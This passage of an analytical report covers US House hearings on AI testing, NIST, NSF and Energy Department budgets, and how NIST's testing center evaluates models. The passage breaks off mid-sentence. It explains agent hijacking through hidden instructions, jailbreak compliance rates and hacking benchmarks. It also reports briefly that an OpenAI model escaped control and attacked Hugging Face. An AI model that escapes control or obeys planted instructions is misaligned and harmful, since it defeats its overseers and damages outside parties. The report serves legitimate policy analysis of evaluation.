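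A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days. The threshold would therefore have left out almost every company and university. It is also easy to check, because developers know roughly how much computing they have used. But it measures a project's size rather than its danger, so it would not cover a smaller model that is especially capable in biology.

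Matheny also proposed a less direct kind of requirement, which would apply only to companies that chose to sell to the government. Government contracts could require cloud providers to check who their customers were before training large models for them, and require AI developers to protect their models against theft.

Chowdhury first asked for access to company data and AI models. Europe's Digital Services Act already gives outside researchers a right to some data from large online platforms, and the British government had announced that Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give it access to their models. She wanted the United States to match both. She also asked for legal protection for people who test AI systems in the public interest, so that a company could not silence them with a lawsuit.

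The panel disagreed most sharply over open models, which anyone can download and run. One of Matheny's moonshots was to build controls into AI chips that would prevent anyone from developing large models without safeguards. Clement Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argued that openness makes AI safer because universities, nonprofits and officials can examine a model without asking its maker. His example was Bloom, an open model that Stanford researchers had rated the most compliant with Europe's draft AI law.

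Delangue was right that open models are much easier to test. But once a developer has released one, nobody can recall it if it does badly on a test, so the findings are less useful for preventing harm. He also said that Hugging Face users had shared over 200,000 open models, including 5,000 in the week before the hearing. A requirement to test them all would have been unworkable, which is probably why Matheny used a threshold.

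Party leaders disagreed less than the witnesses did. Lofgren thought regulation might be necessary and Lucas wanted "proper safeguards without overregulation", according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, but both wanted more research first.

The reporting idea soon became policy when President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above the same threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

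The argument about China had become central by the committee's next major AI hearing, on April 8, 2025. The hearing was about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models had surprised American companies a few months earlier. Obernolte warned in his opening statement against stifling American companies with "burdensome regulations" while China faced fewer constraints, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript. The R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* describes members as particularly worried that DeepSeek could collect users' contracts, documents and financial records for the Chinese Communist Party. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, testified at the hearing.

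Concern about DeepSeek is a decent argument for testing. Nobody can tell whether a foreign model leaks data or contains a hidden weakness without examining it, and an American developer's good intentions don't affect the result. The center later tested DeepSeek's models. Obernolte could therefore support a government evaluator and oppose regulation without contradicting himself, and this has become the usual Republican position on the committee.

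In December 2026, Tao went further and asked for "strenuous testing and regulation of new models and capabilities", but he did not say which agency should regulate or what tests a model would have to pass. Three days later, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals in Congress for a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models.

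Much of this dispute would be easier to settle if witnesses distinguished between the things a law might require. Developers can report training runs or give outside testers access while the science is still poor, because neither requires knowing what score is safe. A rule that blocks a model because of its score does require that knowledge. The testimony from Tabassi in 2022 to Tao in 2026 gives little reason to think that evaluators have it for most risks, though they may know enough about a few narrow ones.

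### Whether the government needs its own testers

The witnesses' 2023 proposals did not require a large government testing staff. Matheny asked for enough resources for NIST to keep applying its risk framework and to participate fully in the main international committee on AI standards. Chowdhury imagined many independent testers outside government, some of them publicly funded. She also wanted a central body without regulatory powers to study AI policy, share good practice and promote compatible licensing rules.

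Like the body Chowdhury proposed, the institute at NIST, announced less than five months later, has no power to regulate, but it tests models only with the companies' consent. Chowdhury had emphasized testing by people who do not depend on a company's goodwill. She described how companies normally invite outside experts to attack a model in private and then decide what the public will learn. She had done such work inside companies and said her former colleagues held high ethical standards, but she argued that someone whose job is to protect the public should also be able to examine the models.

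She told members that she was helping to organize a public exercise in which thousands of people would try to make models produce harmful content. The exercise took place that August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Such an event can quickly find many different failures, but it cannot measure how common they are in ordinary use, and volunteers cannot use classified knowledge of nuclear weapons to test a chatbot.

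The government has two advantages there. It can bring in people with security clearances, and it does not sell a competing product. The Energy Department's laboratories also have the expertise and the computers. At a joint hearing of two subcommittees in February 2024 on AI at the federal science agencies, Brandon Williams of New York, who chaired one of the subcommittees, pointed out that the department ran four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers. He was mainly interested in discovery, such as screening billions of possible drugs against particular cancers. By December 2026, Tao was asking the government to use the laboratories' expertise to reduce the risks of AI.

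The shortage of trained people has persisted through all of these proposals. In 2023 Chowdhury said that new laws were requiring audits of algorithms before there were enough trained auditors. In 2026 Tao said the country needed to "vastly increase" the number of people able to explain, audit and control AI systems. A government center, a network of outside testers and a set of national laboratories would all hire from the same small group and compete for them with the companies whose models they test.

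### What testers would cost

On July 22, 2026, Kratsios testified before the full committee on the research budget for fiscal 2027, again as the only witness. The hearing charter, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), lists three key questions, which cover spending priorities, national security and technological dominance, and the administration's "Gold Standard Science" principles. None is specifically about AI evaluation, although the background pages mention a request to raise the center's budget to $27 million.

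The hearing came a day after OpenAI disclosed that it had lost control of a model that then attacked Hugging Face, the company whose head had testified in 2023. Obernolte said this showed how urgent the center's work was and asked Kratsios whether the center had enough money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes Kratsios as answering that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". He explained that people who can test advanced models earn far more in industry, and said he wanted the center to be able to bring them into government for "tours of duty".

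He did not name a figure, but his answer was friendlier than the one he gave in January about making the center permanent. The OpenAI incident may have changed the mood, or officials may find it easier to welcome money in general than to endorse a particular bill.

Obernolte thought the center would eventually need close to $100 million a year. According to FedScoop, its fiscal 2026 funding was $10 million, the same as in the two previous years, and Obernolte's bill would cap funding at $20 million a year. When the committee voted on the bill in June, he offered an amendment to raise the cap to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know what the center would need. Lofgren said she would have voted for it.

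The testimony gives little basis for choosing between $20 million and $100 million. A serious estimate would start with how many models the center should test in a year, how many people and how much computing each test takes, and what salary would persuade a good tester to leave a company for two years. Neither man gave those numbers at the hearing, according to FedScoop's account. The center's staff could have supplied at least some of them.

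Obernolte's figure looks modest next to the cost of training an advanced model. In June 2023 the investor Shahin Farshchi told the committee that the most advanced models already cost more than $100 million each to train. The center's whole budget for 2026, $10 million, is less than a tenth of that. Testing a model costs much less than training it, so the two budgets need not match, but the center's has to cover several developers, foreign models, standards work and guidance for industry.

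Tours of duty are a sensible answer to the pay problem, but a tester who expects to return to industry in two years may be reluctant to embarrass a future employer. None of the reported exchanges dealt with this conflict. Rules against testing the models of a recent or likely employer could probably manage it, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so such rules would soon exclude many of the best candidates.

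### The hearing of December 1, 2026

The most recent hearing was titled "Innovation at Work: How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery". The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) lists Tao, Gevorg Grigoryan of Generate:Biomedicines, Donald Overton Jr. of A11yVets and Olivia Gámez Holzhaus of Rhodium Scientific as witnesses. Three of the four led or had founded an organization, and none came from a federal agency or an AI developer.

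Tao spent much of his testimony on what had gone wrong in mathematics, which he called a "cautionary tale" about Silicon Valley's careless deployment of AI. He said that difficult answers used to come only after somebody understood the problem, but now they arrive long before the understanding does. Students use AI to finish assignments and do not develop their own intuition, he said. He compared this to the agricultural revolution of the twentieth century, which relieved famine but left the world with unhealthy diets and unsustainable farming.

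This matters for evaluation because people can rely on a correct proof that no expert can explain by checking each step, but they need some other reason to trust a drug design or an engineering plan that no expert can explain. Tao proposed more human expertise, with federal support for research on AI and on the sciences that use it.

He also proposed that Congress restore the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave it technical advice from the early 1970s until the office lost its funding in 1995. A restored office could tell members what a test result means, or how large a testing center ought to be, before they had to vote, though it would not test models itself. Members now get much of that advice from witnesses' five-minute statements. An office with its own experts would have been useful when Obernolte had to withdraw his amendment for lack of a reliable number.

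Tao strongly recommended that the government test AI, but his written testimony did not mention NIST or its center, which already does such testing. This may be because the hearing was about scientific discovery, but it left the subcommittee without his view on whether the center could carry out his recommendation.

### Who was invited

| Date | Subject | Speakers included |
|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2022 | Trustworthy AI | Tabassi (NIST), Isbell (Georgia Tech), Crenshaw (U.S. Chamber of Commerce), Navrina Singh (Credo AI) |
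| June 22, 2023 | AI and the national interest | Matheny (RAND), Farshchi (Lux Capital), Delangue (Hugging Face), Chowdhury (Harvard), Dewey Murdick (Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology) |
| October 18, 2023 | Managing AI risk | Tabassi (NIST) |
| February 2024 | AI at the federal science agencies | Williams (subcommittee chair) |
| April 8, 2025 | DeepSeek | Thierer (R Street Institute) |
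| January 14, 2026 | AI Action Plan | Kratsios (White House) |
| July 22, 2026 | Fiscal 2027 research budget | Kratsios (White House) |
| December 1, 2026 | AI in daily life and discovery | Tao (UCLA), Grigoryan (Generate:Biomedicines), Overton (A11yVets), Holzhaus (Rhodium Scientific) |

Fourteen people testified at the hearings of September 2022 and June 2023 and the three in 2026, and Kratsios appeared twice. In the first two hearings, most of the panel could speak about testing or managing AI from experience. Singh's company, for example, helps organizations measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. The 2026 witnesses were one White House official, one mathematician and three leaders of organizations outside the AI industry. The committee therefore heard from more people with testing experience in 2022 and 2023, before the government had a testing center, than it has this year.

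None of the 14 witnesses worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another developer of frontier models. Stanciuc reported that House Democrats asked to hear from chief executives in August, who would fill part of that gap. But they are probably not the best witnesses on testing, because the engineer who ran the test that went wrong would know far more about why a model escaped.

None of these witnesses worked at the center, either. Tabassi spoke for NIST before the center existed, and Kratsios does not run it. The Senate confirmed Arvind Raman as head of NIST in May 2026, two months before a budget hearing that covered the agency, but the committee called only Kratsios. Raman would have been a better person to ask how many testers $27 million would fund.

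The five panels lacked two other kinds of expert. They had no specialists in measurement, such as statisticians or psychometricians, who study what a test score can and cannot support. Isbell came closest, with an example from criminal justice. They also had no one harmed by a bad result, such as a defendant with a mistaken risk score or a company whose systems were breached by an AI under test. Hugging Face now belongs in that second group. Delangue testified about the benefits of open AI three years before the attack, and he would have a good deal to add about how a failed test harms people outside it.

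## What NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department contribute

The center at NIST runs the government's best-known AI tests, but other federal offices supply much of the science behind such tests. NIST's laboratories develop methods and take them to standards bodies. The National Science Foundation pays for university research, and the Energy Department has supercomputers and nuclear weapons experts.

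Of the three agencies, NIST has the clearest duty to measure AI but the least money. Zhang (2026) reported in *Congress Set to Finalize Science Budgets Rejecting Trump Cuts* that Congress settled on fiscal 2026 budgets of $1.18 billion for NIST, $8.75 billion for NSF and $8.4 billion for the Energy Department's Office of Science. The NIST figure includes at least $55 million for AI research and measurement but excludes earmarks, the sums that members of Congress direct to particular outside projects.

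### How a measurement becomes a standard

Most of NIST's technical work on AI outside the center takes place in its Information Technology Laboratory. In a March briefing for its outside advisers, NIST (2026) said the laboratory's aims include changing how people measure the trustworthiness of AI systems and positioning the United States to "dominate" technical standards for AI.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft paper that staff circulated in June 2021 before a workshop, described the agency's research on metrics and measurement methods. Researchers have to work out what to measure, and how much the results vary from one run to the next, before anyone can sensibly write a specification. NIST also builds tools such as Dioptra, free software released in July 2024 that helps developers find out how much a given kind of attack degrades an AI system's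 performance.

Staff then write draft guidance and invite the public to comment. One recent draft is called TEVV-Athlon, after "test, evaluation, verification and validation." Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its purpose. The draft sets out four stages for an organization to design its own assessment instead of using a general-purpose test, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) by ANSI, the private body that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States. The comment period ended on October 6, 2026.

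Comments can improve a draft a good deal. For example, a hospital may point out that it can't afford a test, or a statistician may notice that the sample is too small. But NIST alone decides which comments to accept, so the final document is one agency's advice.

A consensus standard has to go through a standards body, such as the joint AI committee of the two main international standards organizations. Its members, many of them company employees, propose text, object to it and vote. Consensus here means general agreement, which need not be unanimous, with no important group still firmly opposed on a point of substance.

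NIST can take part in these standards bodies but does not control them. In March 2025 it began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", early texts that a standards body can take over and change. After asking for suggestions, NIST chose two topics, AI testing and the documentation of models and datasets. A year later, almost five years after the 2021 workshop, it had published outlines for both but no full draft, and the standards bodies still had their own work to do.

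That is slow for a field in which developers release new models every few months. A standard for a particular chemistry test would probably be out of date by the time it was published. General rules for designing and reporting tests could last much longer, and NIST has sensibly put most of its effort into those.

Company participation also has drawbacks. Engineers who build models know which tests are practical, but their employers prefer tests that their own products pass. A large developer can also pay someone to attend meetings for years, which a small research group usually cannot.

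### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, went through most of this process but not the last step, adoption by a standards body, although people often call it a standard. Work began with a public request for information, followed by several drafts, rounds of comments and workshops, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The agency published version 1.0 on January 26, 2023.

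NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a hospital wants software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis. Under "govern", the hospital decides who is responsible for the software and who can switch it off. Under "map", it describes the patients and what happens if a warning comes late. Under "measure", it finds out how often the software misses cases and whether it misses them more often in some groups of patients. Under "manage", it decides whether to use the software, restrict it or drop it.

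NIST's framework does not set an acceptable miss rate. NIST left that to each organization, which makes the framework usable in almost any industry but also allows two hospitals to follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same software. Someone who hears that a company follows the framework learns something about its procedures but very little about how well its AI works.

NIST adds "profiles" that apply the general advice to a particular area. It published one for generative AI in July 2024. On April 7, 2026, it released a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure.

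NIST is revising the framework. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. More than a year later, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* still described the new version as in progress, so version 1.0 remains current, although users know that parts of it will be removed.

The administration argues that NIST should stick to measurement and stay out of politics, as Kratsios told the committee in January. That is a reasonable aim for a measurement agency, but a White House list of subjects to delete is a strange way to achieve it. The practical effect may be small, since a hospital can still compare miss rates between groups of patients whether or not the framework mentions diversity. The larger risk is to the framework's reputation. Companies and foreign governments trusted the first version partly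 because NIST developed it in public, and it is unclear whether the agency will do the same with the revision.

### Tests with hidden questions

On July 27, 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE, which tests models on data their developers have not seen. The Information Technology Laboratory runs it separately from the center's work.

The test data is hidden so that a model can't raise its score by memorizing the answers. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model can solve 60% of such questions. If 50 of the 200 were in its training data and it memorized the answers, it gets all 50 right, plus 90 of the other 150. It then scores 140 out of 200, or 70%, which is ten percentage points too high.

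If a model has memorized a share *c* of the questions and can solve a share *p* of the rest, its expected score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. This exceeds its true score *p* by *c*(1 − *p*), so weak models gain more than strong ones. A model that can really solve 90% of such questions would gain only 2.5 points from the same 50 leaked answers. Leaked questions therefore also make the gaps between models look smaller.

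AITE has two kinds of participant, according to the road map from NIST (2026). "Data providers" supply a dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it. "Model providers" submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment and scores them the same way, so developers can compare their models without seeing the questions. It plans to publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores with measures of uncertainty.

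This could be particularly useful to a laboratory or company that wants to learn which model works best on its own problem without giving sensitive data to any developer. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive but not secret material.

AITE is still small, having opened with three tests and results from one model. All three tests are image-analysis tasks for models that handle both pictures and text, and they cover quantum dots (tiny structures used in some quantum computers), genomic data and events in video, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests, but it will add only a "very limited number" in the first of four phases and has set no dates for the other three.

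The first tests in NIST's AI evaluation program measure skill at scientific and public safety tasks. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described the program as focused on safety analysis, which overstates what it can do at present, because a model that reads images of quantum dots well may still help someone build a weapon. NIST also warns that results on these few tasks may not carry over to new ones.

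Hidden questions also have drawbacks. Outside researchers cannot check them for mistakes, so they have to trust NIST and the data provider. A developer can also get an inflated score without seeing the questions, by submitting many versions of a model and keeping the best. On a 200-question test, a model that really solves 60% will typically score three or four points above or below that by chance. The best score among 20 equally good versions would be about six points too high if their errors were independent. Limiting repeat entries or using new questions each year would reduce the problem.

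AITE also depends on volunteers, and NIST is short of specialists. At the March briefing, NIST staff asked the advisers how the agency could recruit talented AI researchers faster.

### University research and shared computers

NSF pays researchers, mostly at universities, to develop ways of testing AI models, and does not normally test models itself. In 2023, for example, it began Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million program with the foundation Open Philanthropy. The program funds research on keeping machine-learning systems safe when conditions differ from those in training.

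Researchers send NSF proposals, outside experts review them, and the agency funds the best, typically for several years. The grants produce published papers, software and trained students, some of whom may become the evaluators that witnesses told the committee were scarce. This process works well for developing the statistics of testing or finding out why a benchmark gives misleading results, but it is poorly suited to examining a model that comes out next month.

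The administration requested $655.2 million for AI at NSF in fiscal 2027, less than the agency planned to spend in 2025, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. That total covers all kinds of AI research, so it does not show how much would go to evaluation.

NSF estimates that under the same request it would fund 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%. This would probably hurt young fields such as AI evaluation most, because reviewers tend to choose established methods and familiar applicants when there is very little money to award.

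NSF also has problems that more money would not solve. On April 25, 2026, President Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which sets the agency's policies and approves its largest awards, and the seats were still empty in early July. An executive order from August 2025 requires senior political appointees to review discretionary grants. Kovac reported that when members at the July hearing asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, he said he was not aware of the details.

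The agency's other main contribution is the National AI Research Resource, which provides computing power and data. Evaluation can require a lot of both. Suppose a university team wants to compare three models on 1,000 tasks and run each task ten times to see how much the results vary. At 50 cents a run, the 30,000 runs cost $15,000, which a grant might cover. If each run takes an AI agent an hour and costs $10, the total is $300,000. Without help, the team will use fewer tasks or skip the repeats, and its results will be less reliable.

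In a 2026 letter to House appropriators, a coalition of science groups called the resource "nascent" and noted that it was in a small pilot phase (McKenzie, 2026, *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*). At the January hearing, Obernolte praised the AI Action Plan for continuing the resource, and a bill before Congress would make it permanent. NSF is also paying for a large new research computer at the University of Texas, with $81.5 million requested for construction in 2027.

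Academics need more than computing power to examine the most important models. They can usually only query a closed model through the developer's servers, under the developer's terms. The legal protection for independent testers that Chowdhury requested in 2023 would also help them.

### Supercomputers and nuclear secrets

The Energy Department has far more people and equipment than the other two agencies. Its Office of Science supports about 22,000 researchers at 17 national laboratories and more than 300 universities, according to FAS's *2026's Roaring Start* (2026). Congress gave the office's computing program a 7.7% funding increase for fiscal 2026 and said it expected the program to lead the department's work on AI.

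The Energy Department's rarest asset for AI evaluation is its knowledge of nuclear weapons. If a chatbot describes part of a weapon design, only someone with the right clearance can tell whether the description is correct, and telling the chatbot's developer may itself reveal a secret. NIST needs help to do this work, and the department belongs to the task force on national security testing that NIST's center leads.

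The department's nuclear security agency also began testing Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had built a classifier, a program that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones such as students' homework questions. It was correct about 96% of the time in preliminary tests. The partnership shows that the laboratories' knowledge can lead to a safeguard a company can use, although outsiders cannot fully check the work.

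Much of the dangerous information in biology and chemistry is already public, so it is hard to determine how much a model adds to someone's ability to cause harm. The national laboratories have scientists in these fields, but so do universities, private companies and other agencies. The task force also includes the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense.

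The supercomputers are useful to evaluators mainly if a model can run on them. A developer normally keeps a closed model on its own servers, where a government tester should not send classified questions. Either the company lets the government hold a copy, or the tester uses unclassified questions and learns less. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which shows that the first option is possible. But that agreement was for research, and a company might be less willing to hand over a model for a test that could embarrass it.

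It is unclear how many people at the laboratories test AI models or how many models they could examine in a year. The department's size can give a misleading impression of this capacity, because most of its scientists work on other things and its computers are already in heavy demand for physics, climate and weapons research. Like NIST, the department has no general power to make a developer submit a model, though some members of Congress want to give it one.

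The Energy Department's largest AI project, the Genesis Mission, focuses more on using AI for science than on testing it. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to connect the government's supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Congress had already provided $150 million to prepare the department's scientific data for AI and $115 million to speed up national security work with AI. In July 2026, Kratsios announced that NSF, NASA and other agencies will provide $5 billion for AI in science.

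The mission could still help evaluation. Well-organized, unpublished experimental data would make excellent hidden tests of the kind AITE needs. But if the department trains new models on all of its best data, it will have little left to test them on. Setting aside part of each dataset would take little effort at the start but would be almost impossible after models have been trained on all of it.

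Progress toward the mission's main goal is also hard to measure because there is no agreed measure of research productivity. Counting papers would repeat the mistake Isbell described with arrest records, because AI makes papers easier to write whether or not it makes discoveries more common.

The mission also makes the department a partner of companies it may have to test. In December 2025, the department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It would be wise to assign research and testing to different people, although scientists who rely on a company's model for their own research may still test it honestly.

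### The budget fight

Stevens told the January hearing that the president's proposed fiscal 2026 cut to NIST, of $325 million and about 500 jobs, would hurt the agency's AI work and weaken standards for cybersecurity and privacy, according to Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026). The House had already rejected the cut six days earlier in a spending package that passed 397–28, and the Senate passed the package 82–15 the day after the hearing, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The president signed the package that month.

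NIST ended up with a 2.3% funding increase, not counting earmarks. But the vote did not bring back staff who had already left, including the more than 400 whose firing Subramanyam raised at the same hearing, so the agency may still lack the people to use the money well.

The administration tried again for fiscal 2027. The table shows the figures in billions of dollars. They come from the committee's July charter, Zhang's and McKenzie's reports, and a comparison by the American Geophysical Union (AGU 2026). The House figure for the Office of Science comes from the newsletter *Appropriations Update*.

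| | 2025 | 2026 request | 2026 final | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, without earmarks | 1.16 | about 0.83 | 1.18 | 0.85 | about 1.0 |
| NSF | 9.06 | 3.90 | 8.75 | 3.96 | 7.0 |
| Energy Department's Office of Science | 8.24 | 7.09 | 8.40 | about 7.3 | 8.53 |

The 2026 request for NIST is the 2025 budget minus the cut Stevens cited. The 2027 request for the Office of Science is less certain. The table's figure is based on the $1.1 billion cut described by the news service that publishes McKenzie's reports, but the newsletter put the request at $9.5 billion. A cut seems more likely because the administration had asked for a similar one the year before.

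The committee's charter shows NIST's budget falling by $993 million, or 54%. The figure is accurate but makes the proposal look worse than it is, because about two-thirds of the drop is earmarks that Congress had described as one-time projects. Without the earmarks, the cut is about $330 million, or 28%. More than half of that would come from closing the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advises small manufacturers. NIST's research and services would lose about $115 million and its construction budget about $40 million.

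The exception is NIST's AI budget, which would rise from $56 million to $73 million and pay for 34 new positions. Nearly all of the increase would go to the center, though. The rest of the agency's AI measurement work would get about $46 million, roughly what it has now, so the increase would do little for standards, the framework or AITE.

NIST's funding for quantum technology would fall by $28 million and its funding for biotechnology by $19 million, each a cut of close to a third. This matters for AI because testing a model on a subject requires people who can measure the subject itself. Two of AITE's first three tests use quantum and genomic data. Testing whether a model gives useful advice on handling a virus also requires biologists who can judge the advice.

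In its budget request, the administration said the NIST cuts would end "wasteful spending" and accused the agency of having a "radical climate agenda," McKenzie reported. It also argued that the manufacturing centers should support themselves. In January, Kratsios said the administration had kept its proposed AI funding steady while trying to "right-size" the budget. This argument is stronger because protecting the most important work makes sense if money is tight.

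The 2027 budget request, released three months later, supports his claim for NIST but not for NSF, whose AI funding would fall along with its other research priorities. The argument about climate research doesn't explain that cut, or the cuts to quantum technology and biotechnology, which the administration calls priorities.

Critics answer that AI research cannot do well while other scientific research is being cut. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said the House bill would weaken American competitiveness by cutting billions from research and education. University groups pointed out that China had recently overtaken the United States in research spending. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Science Survives Existential Threat From Trump Budget*, Senator Maria Cantwell's office called the 2026 proposals an "existential threat" to the science agencies.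 That description seems fair for NSF, which would have lost 57% of its budget, but exaggerated for NIST.

On AI evaluation, the critics have the better argument about NSF. If the government wants more testers but cuts the grants that train them, it will have to hire from the companies whose models it tests. The critics' case on NIST is more mixed, because the manufacturing program has little to do with testing AI.

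The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill for NIST and NSF on May 13 by 32 votes to 28, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). The bill would cut NSF by 20% and NIST by about $160 million. These cuts are much smaller than the president wanted but far larger than Congress accepted for 2026.

Congress did not finish the 2027 spending bills before the fiscal year began in October. It passed a stopgap that keeps funding at 2026 levels through December 11, by 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House, according to Harvard's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) generally funds projects that agencies were already carrying out in 2026. The stopgap spares NSF and NIST the proposed cuts for now,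 but it also delays the extra $17 million for AI at NIST and the 34 new positions.

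## How the center at NIST tests AI models

NIST's testing center can test open-weight models, such as those from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, without the developer's permission because anyone can download them. The most capable American models are closed, so the center can test them before release only if the developer agrees.

### Agreements with five developers

Five American developers had agreements with the center by May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic reached theirs in 2024, when the center was still the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the department had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, and that they were still in force.

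The agreements let the government evaluate a model before and after its release and do related research with the developer. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center said it had completed more than 40 such evaluations, including tests of advanced models not yet released. It did not name the models.

The announcement was the fullest official account of what the three companies had agreed to, but it stayed online for less than a week. By the afternoon of Monday, May 11, its web address led to an error message and later to the center's site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Commerce gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Two people familiar with the center later told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models,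 so the deletion does not seem to have ended the agreements.

### From access to a report

Developers who offer the center a new model before release often supply a version with reduced safeguards or none. A public chatbot may refuse to write an attack on a computer, which leaves testers unable to tell whether it could have written one. The center can test the public version separately to see how well its safeguards work.

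For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI measured the abilities of American models with their "system-level" safeguards turned off, such as separate programs that block dangerous requests, but kept the refusals that developers had trained into the models. The center's scores might therefore understate what a thief could get out of one of these models by retraining it.

The center then chooses which risks to test. Its mandate emphasizes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but most of its published results on dangerous abilities concern hacking, partly because a computer can score those tests by checking whether an attack worked. Biology tests also need expert judges, and publishing the questions might help someone do harm. The center's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured only whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers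 were right. It is therefore a test of safeguards and a poor measure of how much the model knows.

ExploitBench, a public test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is a good example of a hacking test. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The scoring program checks for 16 "flags," which range from reaching the faulty code and crashing V8 to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the percentage of flags the model captures, so a model can score fairly well without taking control of a machine.

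For tasks like these, the center connects the model to a simple program that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. A model with more attempts will usually solve more tasks, so the center also limits how much text the model can process, measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Output tokens count in full, and new input tokens count at 23%. All input, including text that the model rereads at each step, counts at another 2%. A model that writes 400,000 tokens, reads a million new ones and takes in 15 million in total has used 400,000 + 230,000 + 300,000, or 930,000 weighted tokens, which is just within the limit of one million on two of the center's tests.

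Budget limits make comparisons between models fairer, but the scores then measure only what a model can do within that budget, and a foreign intelligence service could spend much more.

Finally, the center reports its findings. Developers can use them to improve their products but do not have to. Experts from other agencies may take part in the testing, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, the interagency group the center leads. The agreements also allow classified testing.

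The public sees much less. All the full evaluations of individual models that NIST lists since mid-2025 are of Chinese models, with American ones included only for comparison. Earlier, in late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published joint pre-release tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer, although the one on GLM-5.2 came out in July.

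### What the center found in Chinese models

The center published its first large comparison on September 30, 2025. The center tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) on 19 benchmarks against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark.

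The size of the gap depended heavily on the subject. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 73.5% and V3.1 solved 40%, according to figures CAISI published that December. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8% and V3.1 scored 89%.

DeepSeek did worst on security. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will obey them. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as those built on the American frontier models. Testers also used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around safeguards. With it, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 12-fold figure is harder to interpret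 on its own, because 12% against 1% and 60% against 5% give the same ratio.

Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." The scores support the claim that DeepSeek was behind at the time. Whether a company should rely on a foreign model also depends on price, where the model runs and what the company uses it for.

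Some of the findings soon became outdated. In 2025 one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. When the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it found the model cheaper than its closest American competitor, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. The 2025 report also measured how often models repeated Chinese government narratives, which the 2026 assessments did not.

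CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and reported that, overall, the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results put the gap at about two months. The center had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Two of the benchmarks used tasks that are not public.

To get the eight months, the center used item response theory, which psychologists developed for school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

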